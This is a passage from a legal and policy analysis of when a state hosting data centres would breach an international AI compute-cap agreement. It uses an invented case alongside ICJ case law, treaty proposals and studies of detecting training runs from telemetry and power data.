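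State H resembles the coastal state, and State D resembles the flag state. State H can inspect the chips, while State D can question F's directors, fine the company and seize its accounts. An agreement could therefore require both to act, and neither could use the other's responsibility as an excuse for not acting. The comparison is limited because the Tribunal relied on duties in the Law of the Sea Convention, including long-established duties of flag states towards their ships. No comparable treaty requires a state to supervise its technology companies' computing abroad, so the agreement itself would have to impose that duty on State D.

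### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the invented case. States would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP and get the coalition's approval before they began, and the coalition would monitor them. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23 FLOP.

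Article I would oblige each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV would bar a party from conducting training above the limits or permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also require a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it to the treaty's agency and halt it.

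State H would have very little time to halt such a run, because P's cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours at 40% of its rated speed. The draft therefore relies heavily on controlling chips in advance. Under Article V, each party must ensure that every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips is in a declared facility that international staff monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. P's cluster is thousands of times larger, so it would need monitoring from the start.

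Article IV has a serious weakness when a foreign firm directs the training. F conducts the run, but F is a company in State D, and it is unclear whether renting chips makes it an entity "within" State H's jurisdiction. P is within that jurisdiction but could argue that it supplies electricity and machines and does not conduct training. State H might then claim that it permitted no entity within its jurisdiction to do anything forbidden.

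State N would have good replies. States ordinarily have jurisdiction over what happens on their territory, and F's computation happens there. Article I refers to borders, and an agreement meant to stop dangerous training everywhere would make little sense if a foreign tenant could escape it. These replies would probably succeed, but the parties could make them unnecessary by drafting the clause to cover any training that uses computers on a party's territory.

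The draft also does not settle whether State H must succeed in preventing prohibited training or only make an effort to prevent it. The commentary to Article I says that an escape from the ban "cannot be allowed to happen even once", which supports reading the duties as obligations of result. State H would answer that courts have read "prevent" and "ensure" as requiring effort, and that "not permit" does not clearly demand more. The website version acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law and expect governments and experts to revise the text.

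The limits could also change quickly. The coalition's technical head could alter a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the executive council approved it for longer. A run that was lawful when F started it might become prohibited before it finished. State H's ministers would need domestic powers to stop it without first passing a new law, and the draft would have to specify how soon they must act.

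### Other proposals

Earlier proposals differ widely on which training runs to forbid. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Bilge that would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil's proposal would let only a multinational consortium train above 10^24 FLOP. Both proposals would forbid F's run, but only Bilge's would forbid a private run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

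The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues for a framework convention, a type of agreement in which states usually accept general aims first and negotiate detailed protocols later. According to the review, the proposal defines its thresholds by risk rather than by FLOP. A joint international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models that posed an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

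The parties would care mainly about risk, and a fixed FLOP limit becomes a worse measure of it as developers learn to do more with less computation. But a host state would find CIGI's risk thresholds difficult to apply by itself. Its inspectors can estimate a run's size from the number of chips and the hours of use, but they cannot tell from this whether the resulting model will be tolerable, and even F may not know until the training is finished. State H's duty would be workable only if an international body classified each run beforehand, or if a protocol translated the risk levels into something officials could measure. A state might also join the convention but not the protocol that set the limit.

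Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national law. States could, for example, require approval before training begins and reports on how data centers are used, while an international agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. Under such an agreement, State H would probably be judged on whether it had set up and run the required system, so a single prohibited run that the system failed to prevent would not automatically put it in breach.

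*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better model for a host state because it expressly requires governments to regulate private persons. An agreement modeled only on the Non-Proliferation Treaty might prohibit State H from training large models itself without adequately covering the foreign firms that use its data centers.

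### Two clauses applied to F's run

A clause that required State H to make an effort might read:

*Each Party shall take all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent any training run above 10^26 FLOP from using computers on its territory for any part of the run, whoever directs it.*

A clause that required a result might read:

*No training run above 10^26 FLOP shall use computers on a Party's territory for any part of the run, whoever directs it. A Party is responsible for such a run even if it took all reasonable measures to prevent it.*

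Both clauses refer to computers on the party's territory, so State H could not excuse itself by arguing that F is foreign. Both also cover a training run that F splits between countries, which matters because Chinese developers reportedly do only part of their large runs abroad. The result clause needs its second sentence because a court might otherwise read even firm language as a duty to make an effort, as the seabed chamber did with "ensure".

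Suppose State H had a suitable law, required P to report large customers and sent competent inspectors, but F deceived everyone by presenting its run as many small, unrelated jobs. State H would probably not be in breach of the effort clause, but it would be in breach of the result clause once the run passed 10^26 FLOP.

If State H had passed no law and employed no inspectors, it would breach both clauses. A law that nobody enforced would hardly help it under the effort clause, because the seabed chamber adopted the International Court of Justice's view that diligence includes a certain vigilance in enforcement. In the original example, State H's authorities did not stop or report the run, which is enough to breach the result clause. To establish a breach of the effort clause, State N would also need evidence of what the authorities knew and what they could have done.

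One advantage of the result clause is that State N would not have to investigate the workings of a foreign ministry. Another is that State H would have a strong reason to monitor P closely. If one forbidden run could cause irreparable harm, it may seem reasonable for the state that chose to host the chips to bear the risk of deception.

However, governments, especially those of small states in Nauru's position, would be reluctant to accept responsibility for a fraud they could not have detected. The clause could also discourage officials from reporting prohibited training, and an agreement to control AI training depends on such reports. An official who discovered F's run in its sixth week, for example, would have to admit State H's own breach in order to report it.

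A better agreement would combine strict duties with duties of effort, much as the seabed regime does. State H can fully control whether it passes a law, declares its large data centers and forwards the information it receives, so strict duties are fair for those tasks. It cannot fully control F, so a duty of effort is more suitable for preventing the run.

### If the host state never joined

A treaty binds only states that consent to it (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 34). If State H had not joined the agreement, it would not breach the limit by hosting F's run, no matter how many other states had joined.

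The parties could still put pressure on states that stay out. Scher and colleagues propose that parties deny non-parties access to AI chips and assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous development in those countries. Such a clause governs relations among the parties, but it cannot take away State H's rights under general international law, including its right not to be attacked.

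The Security Council could bind host states that do not consent to the agreement. Its Resolution 1540 binds states that never joined the weapons treaties, because all UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A similar resolution on AI training could bind State H, but it would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

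## What must the host state have known?

To hold State H responsible for failing to make an effort, State N needs evidence of what State H's officials knew about F's run. Governments seldom admit to such knowledge, and they hold the files that would prove it. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first contested case, which concerned mines in the Corfu Channel.

### The mines off Saranda

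The Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland coasts of Albania and Greece. In 1946 Britain and Albania disagreed about whether foreign warships needed Albania's permission to use the northern part of the channel. In May an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers there and missed. On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to see whether the Albanians would fire again. Off the Bay of Saranda the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine. The other destroyer, the Volage, took it in tow and struck another mine. By Britain's count the explosions killed 44 men and injured 42.

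The British navy had swept the channel in October 1944 and checked it again in early 1945 without finding any mines. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers found 22 there, all of a German type. Both sides eventually agreed that someone had laid them recently.

The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) records several British theories about Albania's part in the minelaying. Britain never withdrew its claim that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it produced no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain argued harder that two Yugoslav warships had laid them in collusion with Albania. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships a few days before the explosions. The Court considered this insufficient for such a grave charge, and it never established who laid the mines. Britain's remaining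 argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

### Control of territory and proof of knowledge

The Court first held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that the state "knew, or ought to have known" of an unlawful act there. Control alone also does not make the state responsible or shift the burden of proof. State N therefore could not win simply by showing that the chips were in State H.

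However, the Court also held that a state cannot answer an accusation just by saying it knows nothing. Other states may ask it to explain, and it may, "up to a certain point", have to give details of how it used its means of investigating. If State N asked about F's run, State H might have to say which officials had questioned P, and when.

Control of territory also affects what evidence a court will accept. Because a state excludes others from its territory, a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened there. The Court therefore allowed victims "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

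Britain's search for evidence shows why a victim needs this help. Britain swept the mines on 12 and 13 November without Albania's consent. The Court relied on the mines found in the sweep, but it held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. By the same reasoning, State N could not send agents into P's data center to copy the logs, so it would have to build its case mostly from what it could learn outside.

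### How the Court inferred that Albania knew

Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Since May its government had watched the channel closely and insisted that ships ask permission to pass. The acting commander of the coastal defences had received an order that look-out posts must report every movement to him. After the British sweep, Albania protested to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about the minefield, even though laying it without Albania's consent would have seriously violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania also opened no inquiry into the explosions, although Greece immediately set up a commission to investigate them. The Court thought this behaviour was hard to reconcile with ignorance but would make sense if Albania knew about the mines and wanted the circumstances to stay secret.

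The rest of the evidence concerned what a look-out could have seen. According to the Court's naval experts, the minelayers must have spent at least two hours in the area and passed within about 500 metres of the coast. Albania had look-out posts on the heights at Cape Kiephali and St George's Monastery. In January 1949 the experts tested the view from the monastery by watching a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could follow it by eye to about 1,900. They concluded that coastguards keeping a normal look-out in normal weather must have noticed the operation.

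The Court inferred from all this that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government knowing. Albania therefore had a duty to tell shipping in general about the mines and to warn the approaching British ships. The Court based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and the rule that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to infringe other states' rights.

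Albania's duty to warn ships also depended on having enough time. If the minelayers had come only the night before, Albania might not have been able to notify every country's shipping. But a look-out post reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the Saumarez struck a mine. Albania could have warned the squadron in that time but did nothing, so the Court held it responsible for the explosions.

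Similar evidence against State H might include a minister's speech about how closely the government supervises its data centers, the power company's reports on P's consumption, and the government's refusal to open an inquiry after the training run became public. But the comparison is limited, because a coastguard who sees a ship laying mines knows roughly what is happening, while an official who walks through P's data center sees the same racks whether they are training a model or rendering a film.

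### The dissenting judges

The Court decided against Albania by 11 votes to 5. The Soviet judge Krylov, one of the five, pointed out in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov* (1949) that the experts at the monastery had been waiting for the boat on a calm, clear night and knew when it had left port. An Albanian sentry would have been watching on a rainy October night, without knowing that a boat was coming. Krylov accepted that the guards might have seen the minelayers, but wrote, "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities."

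Badawi Pasha (1949) made a similar objection in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*. He found a strong suspicion that Albania knew, but no proof. He noted that Britain had used the same facts to argue for collusion, and the Court had called that a conjecture. He also warned against reading too much into Albania's conduct after the explosions, since an innocent person may behave awkwardly when accused, and a government's actions often reflect internal compromises or foreign advice.

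The complaint about using the same facts twice is not very convincing. A government can know about an operation without having agreed to it, so proving knowledge may take less evidence than proving collusion. Krylov's point about the weather is stronger, because nobody knew which night the minelayers came. The majority would have to answer that the view from the coast and Albania's later silence supported each other, although neither would have been enough alone.

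In *The Corfu Channel Case*, an American commentary on the judgment, Wright (1949) argued that the freer use of indirect evidence had in practice shifted the burden of proof to Albania, although the Court denied this. This is partly true, because a government facing strong circumstantial evidence will lose unless it offers a better explanation. But Albania did not have to prove its ignorance, and would have won if it had left a reasonable doubt.

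Azevedo (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo*, voted with the majority on Albania's responsibility but thought the law was moving towards presumptions that would require an accused state to show that it was not at fault. Under such a rule, which the Court did not adopt, State H would have to prove that it had supervised P properly.

The Court also did not decide whether Albania would have been responsible if it had only been careless. Britain's lawyers had conceded that Albania was not responsible unless it knew. Judge Badawi Pasha rejected responsibility for carelessness anyway, writing that a general duty to keep watch along the coast "does not exist and cannot exist". Judge Winiarski disagreed with him (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Winiarski*, 1949). He did not think Britain had proved that Albania knew, but he argued that Albania's poor watch and failure to investigate were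 an independent ground of responsibility.

### A government that admittedly knew: the Tehran embassy

Knowledge was much easier to prove in the case of the American hostages in Tehran. As militants overran the United States embassy on 4 November 1979, its staff repeatedly asked the Iranian authorities for help. The guards outside did not stop the attack, and the government sent no force to end it. In its 1980 judgment, the Court found that the authorities knew of their duty to protect the embassy, knew from these appeals that they had to act urgently, and had the means to act. Iranian authorities had helped end an earlier attack on the same embassy in February 1979.

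Iran did not take part in the proceedings, so the Court relied on American documents and on press reports from many countries, which agreed on the main facts. It did not need expert evidence. State N should therefore send State H a detailed warning while there is still time to stop the training run, and keep proof that State H received it.

### A serious risk is enough: the Bosnian genocide case

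In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Serbia had long supported those forces with money and supplies. Bosnia accused Serbia of committing genocide through them, of complicity, and of failing to prevent the genocide. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice rejected the first two accusations but held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

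A state that helps people commit genocide is complicit only if it knows at least that they intend to destroy the group. The accusation of complicity against Serbia failed because the evidence did not establish beyond doubt that its leaders knew of the decision to carry out the killings while Serbia was still supplying aid. The Bosnian Serb commanders had made that decision shortly before they carried it out.

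The duty to prevent required less knowledge. It arose as soon as Serbia learned, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk of genocide. Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, knew of the hatred between Serbs and Muslims around Srebrenica, and foreign governments were openly worried about what would happen if the town fell. In 1993 the Court had ordered Serbia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. The Court concluded that the risk must have been clear, and that Serbia had used none of its influence to avert it.

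This distinction would help State N if an AI agreement contained an effort clause. State N would have to prove only that the authorities in State H knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk that the run would pass 10^26 FLOP, not that anyone in State H knew it would. State H's duty to act could then begin in the second week of the run, although State H would breach the clause only if the run later passed the limit.

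The Court limited this reasoning to the Genocide Convention and said it was not setting a general rule for every treaty that requires states to prevent something. An arbitrator in a dispute about computing might therefore choose a different test, particularly if the agreement used the word "knowingly". But when a treaty says only "prevent", the 2007 test is a natural starting point, because a duty to prevent would achieve little if it began only once the harm was certain.

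The 2007 judgment also shows that courts do not always give a victim extra help with evidence. Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes, and Bosnia asked the Court to order the full versions or draw conclusions from Serbia's refusal to produce them. The Court did not order them, observing that Bosnia had extensive other documents, especially from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. If State N could get P's records through a lawsuit or a whistleblower, a court might likewise be less willing to draw inferences from State H's silence.

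### Four standards

These cases, together with some rules from other fields, suggest four standards for what State H must have known.

*Actual knowledge* means that officials were aware of the training run or of the risk. Iran had it in 1979. Lawyers sometimes cite Corfu Channel for the idea that a state is responsible for what it should have known. The Court mentioned that possibility, but the majority found, by inference, that Albania knew.

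*Wilful blindness* covers officials who strongly suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it. The US Supreme Court applied this idea in 2011 to a Hong Kong company that had copied a French firm's deep fryer. The company asked a lawyer to check for American patents but did not tell him that its design was a copy. The court treated the company as knowing of the patent because it believed one very probably existed and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. American export rules also count wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge.

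There is less international authority for treating wilful blindness as knowledge. Harriet Moynihan, writing on Article 16 and states that assist other states, would treat a government as knowing of illegality if it deliberately tries to avoid learning of it despite credible evidence. The International Court of Justice does not appear to have held a state responsible expressly on this ground. The Court would probably not let State H benefit from a minister's instruction never to ask P about its customers, but it could reach that result by inferring that the minister already knew.

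*Constructive knowledge* is what a state should have known had it taken proper care. The best authority is the 2007 judgment. The rule in the Alabama case also required a neutral government to act when it had "reasonable ground" to believe that a ship would go to war. The European Court of Human Rights uses a similar test for complaints that the police failed to protect someone from a criminal. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father. The family lost because they could not identify a moment when the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to their lives.

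*A duty to investigate* requires officials to look, and the state breaches it by not looking, without being treated as knowing anything. Judge Winiarski supported such a duty in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case. The majority also wrote that a judicial investigation was "incumbent, in such a case, on the territorial sovereign", but it used Albania's failure to investigate only as evidence of knowledge. According to the commentary on the ILC's Prevention Articles, a state should take appropriate measures to identify activities that pose a risk of significant cross-border harm. Treaties can be more exact. For example, a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that receives a request to clear up a doubt about its compliance must answer within ten days. Under the UN's voluntary cyber norm, a state should also look into a warning made in good faith.

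Constructive knowledge and a duty to investigate can lead to different results. Suppose F had disguised its run so well that a competent inspector would have found nothing. State H could not then be expected to have known of the run, so a claim based on constructive knowledge would fail. But if State N had sent a warning and State H had ignored it, State H would still have breached a duty to investigate. Any compensation might be small, because an investigation would not have stopped the run.

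### Would constructive knowledge mean monitoring everything?

Opponents of the constructive standard fear that it would become a duty to monitor everything. After a disaster, a judge can nearly always find some inspection that would have revealed the danger. A cautious government might therefore search every server on its territory and read customers' data, which would severely harm privacy and heavily burden small states with few inspectors. Badawi Pasha similarly argued that nobody could call Albania's watch over its coast inadequate without knowing the country's resources and situation at the time.

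Supporters can reply that the test is what a state should *normally* have learned, without an extraordinary search. A court must judge the officials on the information they could have had at the time, as the European Court did in Osman. P's data center is also hard to overlook. It contains 36,000 advanced chips and needs about as much electricity as a small town, so State H's authorities have probably dealt with its building permit and its connection to the grid. Asking who rents such a cluster is a much narrower task than watching every computer in the country.

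That reply is convincing about the cluster's existence but less so about its use. A ministry can know about P's building and power supply without knowing that F is training a model there. To learn that, it must question P or require reports, and whether a competent government would normally do so depends on how many other governments do. If most parties to the agreement required large data centers to identify their customers, State H could hardly call the practice extraordinary.

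The standard may also become stricter as technology improves. Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission in July 2026 that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know, and he asked for a more robust analysis of the phrase "ought to have known". He also wanted courts to take each state's abilities into account. Better tools for monitoring data centers would increase what officials ought to know, but a poor host state might be unable to afford them and so be held to a lower standard, which would give developers a reason to rent there.

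A test of actual knowledge has a worse defect in that it rewards ignorance. State H's safest policy would be to ask P nothing, keep no register and employ nobody who could understand what P was doing. The majority's reasoning in Corfu Channel gives states the same incentive, because the majority treated Albania's declarations of vigilance as evidence of what Albania probably saw. Badawi Pasha objected that a state's declarations cannot increase its duties, but the majority used them only as evidence. Still, a government that watches its data centers closely will find it harder to deny knowledge than one that does not.

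Constructive knowledge is therefore the better basic standard for an AI agreement, provided that the agreement lists the information each party must collect. State H would then know in advance what it had to ask P, and a judge would have less room to decide afterwards that H should also have carried out an inspection.

### What the officials must know about the run

Even a well-informed ministry may know some facts about F's run and not others. The courts' decisions help with some of these facts, but no court has applied those decisions to computing.

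State H probably does not need to know who the customer is. The Court held Albania responsible without finding out who had laid the mines, and Albania's duty to warn ships did not depend on that. Likewise, if State H's officials knew that somebody was using P's machines for a run above the limit, they could order P to stop it without knowing F's name. The name would matter if the agreement made exceptions, for example for a joint international laboratory, because the officials would then need it to tell whether the run was prohibited.

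An official who knows the size of the cluster and the length of the lease can work out roughly how much computing F could do. P's 36,000 chips could reach the training limit in about five weeks, while a tenth as many would need about a year. But F could instead use the chips to run a finished model, in which case no limit on training would apply.

To be responsible, the host state must therefore know that the work is training. Officials might learn this from F's contract, from P's staff or, within limits, from technical signs such as the pattern of power use. If they know only that a large AI company has rented a large cluster, they have reason to ask questions, but it would be unfair to treat them as knowing of a prohibited run.

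Whether the run will exceed the limit depends partly on what F does next. After three weeks F would have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still lawful, and it might intend to stop there. A duty to prevent would do little if State H could wait until the total passed 10^26. Under the approach in the Bosnian case, a serious risk that the run would exceed the limit would be enough to trigger the duty. If officials knew that F had rented the whole cluster for eight weeks to train a single model, they could calculate that the run would probably reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. They could not claim not to know the limit, because State H had agreed to it.

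A duty to report may need a different test. If the agreement required State H to report every run that had exceeded the limit, State H would have to report F's run only if its officials knew, or were in a position to find out, that the run had already exceeded the limit. If the agreement also required State H to report suspected violations, the evidence that triggers the duty to prevent would be enough to trigger the duty to report.

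The hardest case is a run that F divides between countries. Suppose it performs 4 × 10^25 FLOP in State H and the same amount in each of two other states, all to train one model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 4 × 10^25 takes place in any one state. State H's officials could know everything about P's data center and still believe that the run was lawful. The inference in Corfu Channel would not help State N here, because it depended on what Albanian guards could see from their own coast, and State H's officials cannot see data centers abroad.

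State H should have known of the larger run only if something connected the pieces, such as a clause in F's lease or a message from another host. An agreement could deal with this by requiring reports on much smaller runs, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, and having an international agency add them up. State H could then breach the agreement by failing to report its own piece, even if it knew nothing about the others.

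Under a result clause like the one suggested earlier, State H's ignorance of the pieces abroad would be no defence.

### Three versions of the invented case

In each version below, F trains its model entirely in P's data center and passes the limit after about five weeks. State H is a party to an agreement with an effort clause, and its officials know that P's cluster exists.

In the first version, nobody warns State H about F. In the second, State N sends State H a note in the third week that identifies F, P's building and the planned size of the run, with a copy of F's instructions to its engineers attached. In the third, State H's law requires P to report large training jobs. P reports in the second week that F has rented the entire cluster for eight weeks to train one model, but nobody at the ministry opens the report until the run is over.

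| Standard | No warning | Specific warning from State N | P's report left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No. Officials know of the cluster but not of the run. | Yes, at least of a serious risk, once officials have read the note. | Doubtful. The ministry has the information, but no official is aware of it. |
| Wilful blindness | No, unless officials suspected such a run and deliberately avoided asking. | Yes, if they refuse to question P because they fear the answer. | Only if they deliberately left the report unopened. A backlog is not enough. |
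| Constructive knowledge | Uncertain. It depends on whether a competent authority would have asked who was using the cluster, and for what. | Yes. A competent authority would check such a detailed note. | Yes. A competent authority reads the reports that its own law requires. |
| Duty to investigate | Probably no breach, unless the agreement requires routine checks. | Breach if officials make no inquiry. | Breach, because the report called for a follow-up. |

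The second version is the strongest for State N, but a warning is not proof, because a rival government might send false accusations to damage State H's data center industry. The UN experts on cyber operations accepted that a notification does not by itself make a state responsible. The attached instructions matter because State H can check them with P in a day or two. If State N had written only that "dangerous AI training" was taking place somewhere in State H, State H might have had to make some inquiries, but it would be much harder to say that State H knew of F's run.

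P knew everything relevant from the start, but P is a private company, so its knowledge is not State H's. Once the report reaches the ministry, State H has the information in its own files, and a court would be unlikely to excuse State H for leaving the report unread. Whether the court called this actual or constructive knowledge would matter only if the agreement used a word such as "knowingly".

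When the information arrives can also be decisive. P's report reached the ministry three weeks before the run passed the limit, which gave State H ample time to order P to disconnect the machines. If the report had arrived only an hour before, State H would have been less able to act in time than Albania, which had almost two hours and needed only to send a warning.

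## What can a host state find out about the computing in its data centers?

Under a standard of constructive knowledge, State H is responsible only for what a competent authority would have discovered about F's training run. State H's officials can see P's building, its power connection and the chips that pass through customs. P can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. Normally only F knows what model it is training and why.

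### Permits, power and imports

Governments collect most of their information about data centers for other purposes, such as planning and customs. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must also report their energy use and data traffic, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how compute providers could help regulators.

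These records show that a large cluster exists, but not its exact size. A load of 60 megawatts suggests tens of thousands of chips, but consumption also depends on cooling, the model of chip and the type of work. The technology site Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). An agency could find the number by collecting and comparing import declarations.

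In practice, a government may not know who imports the chips for its data centers or who uses them. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, and 55 were operating. On 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that his ministry also had no details of the operators' customers in China.

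Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari planned to check allegations of illegal re-exports against shipping manifests and customs declarations. Those documents could show whether a chip left Malaysia, but not what it was used for while it was there.

### What 36,000 chips could do

If officials know the number and model of P's chips, they can estimate how quickly F could reach the treaty limit. Nvidia rates its B200 chip at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training.

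The American export rules provide a check on this figure. Their measure of chip power, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 scores 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. The rules' threshold of 12 million would equal about 333 B200s, which fits VOA's figure of about 330 advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of the older H100s. That implies 10^15 operations per second for each H100, which is close to Nvidia's rating.

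Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40% of their rated speed, the calculation is:

36,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

At 30% of the rated speed the run would take 48 days, and at 50% it would take 29. The type of arithmetic matters more, because a B200 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and some developers, including DeepSeek, do much of their training with 8-bit numbers. F could then reach the limit in about 18 days, half the time officials would expect if they assumed 16-bit arithmetic.

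The calculation shows only what the cluster could do. F might use an eight-week lease for sixteen lawful runs of 10^25 FLOP each, or for no training at all. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total computing as an upper limit on the size of any single job.

That upper limit helps State H's officials decide which clusters to ignore. A company with 500 B200s would need about seven years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so officials would have little reason to question it about carrying out such a run alone. They could concentrate on the few clusters that are large enough, plus any smaller ones that might be contributing to a run split across several clusters.

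### What the provider sees

P knows much more than the ministry, partly because it has to bill F. Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers already collect customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, along with the type of hardware each customer rents and the hours of use. Providers measure chip-hours themselves, so a customer can hardly falsify them, though it can falsify much of the information about its identity.

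Chip-hours are easy to convert into FLOP. At 40% of their rated speed, B200 chips need about 31 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP, and P's whole cluster supplies 864,000 chip-hours a day. If F had rented every chip since 1 March, P's accounts department could tell the ministry that F might reach the limit in early April.

Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working, and some record how hard each chip is working. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication patterns among the chips and little traffic to the outside world. A cluster that serves a finished model has to exchange messages with users constantly, and its workload usually rises and falls with demand.

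Providers generally design their services so that they cannot inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. P may therefore know that F is training a very large model without knowing whether it is a language model or a weather model, or what F wants it for. F might tell P, but P has few ways to check whether this is true.

P also sees only the computing in its own facilities. F could begin training in another country, then send the partly trained model to P's machines and continue there. The model might be a one-terabyte file, which would be easy to miss among tens of terabytes of training text. A customer that moves between providers can stay below a threshold for total computing at each one while renting unusually powerful clusters. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers watch the rate of computing as well as the total.

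Some newer chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which might eventually let F prove the size of its run without revealing its code. According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use as of 2024.

### How reliably can anyone recognise training?

Earlier software that sorted AI jobs by type reached 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. In 2026, three teams tested ways to recognise training without reading the customer's code.

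*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. P could collect these once a second without slowing F's work. But P could also alter the readings to deceive State H, unless the chips were protected against tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. An inspector could own the probe, but would have to get inside the data center and probably keep someone there to guard it.

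Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility's power supply. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. The meter would need only two readings a second.

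| Study | Training without disguise | Hardest disguise tested | What the test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of jobs classified correctly; 1.1% of training missed; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% accuracy on the most difficult jobs | 1,404 runs on computers with up to eight chips |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, use of a finished model, and other computing | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at that disguise | One H200 chip |
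| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms | Simulated power data |

Even with these error rates, most alarms in routine screening could be false. Suppose State H applied Rahman and Tajdari's method to 1,000 jobs, of which 10 were training. It would probably flag all 10, but also about 30 other jobs, so three quarters of the alarms would be false. Officials would get fewer false alarms if they first excluded every cluster too small to matter. They could then call the provider about each remaining alarm.

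A correct alarm would show only that F was training a model, which is lawful below 10^26 FLOP. Officials would also need P's chip-hours to judge whether the run was likely to pass the limit. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other work with a similar rhythm would trigger their meter too.

Disguising a training run may require much more computation. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found varies the amount of work in each training step, and in small experiments it took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for a very large model, a run that normally took 36 days would take between 69 and 131 days. The additional FLOP would also count towards the treaty limit.

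Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a real cluster of 36,000 chips, so a court would be unlikely to call State H careless for not installing an experimental power meter. State H would find it harder to explain why it never asked for P's billing records, which already exist and need no new technology.

### Identifying the customer

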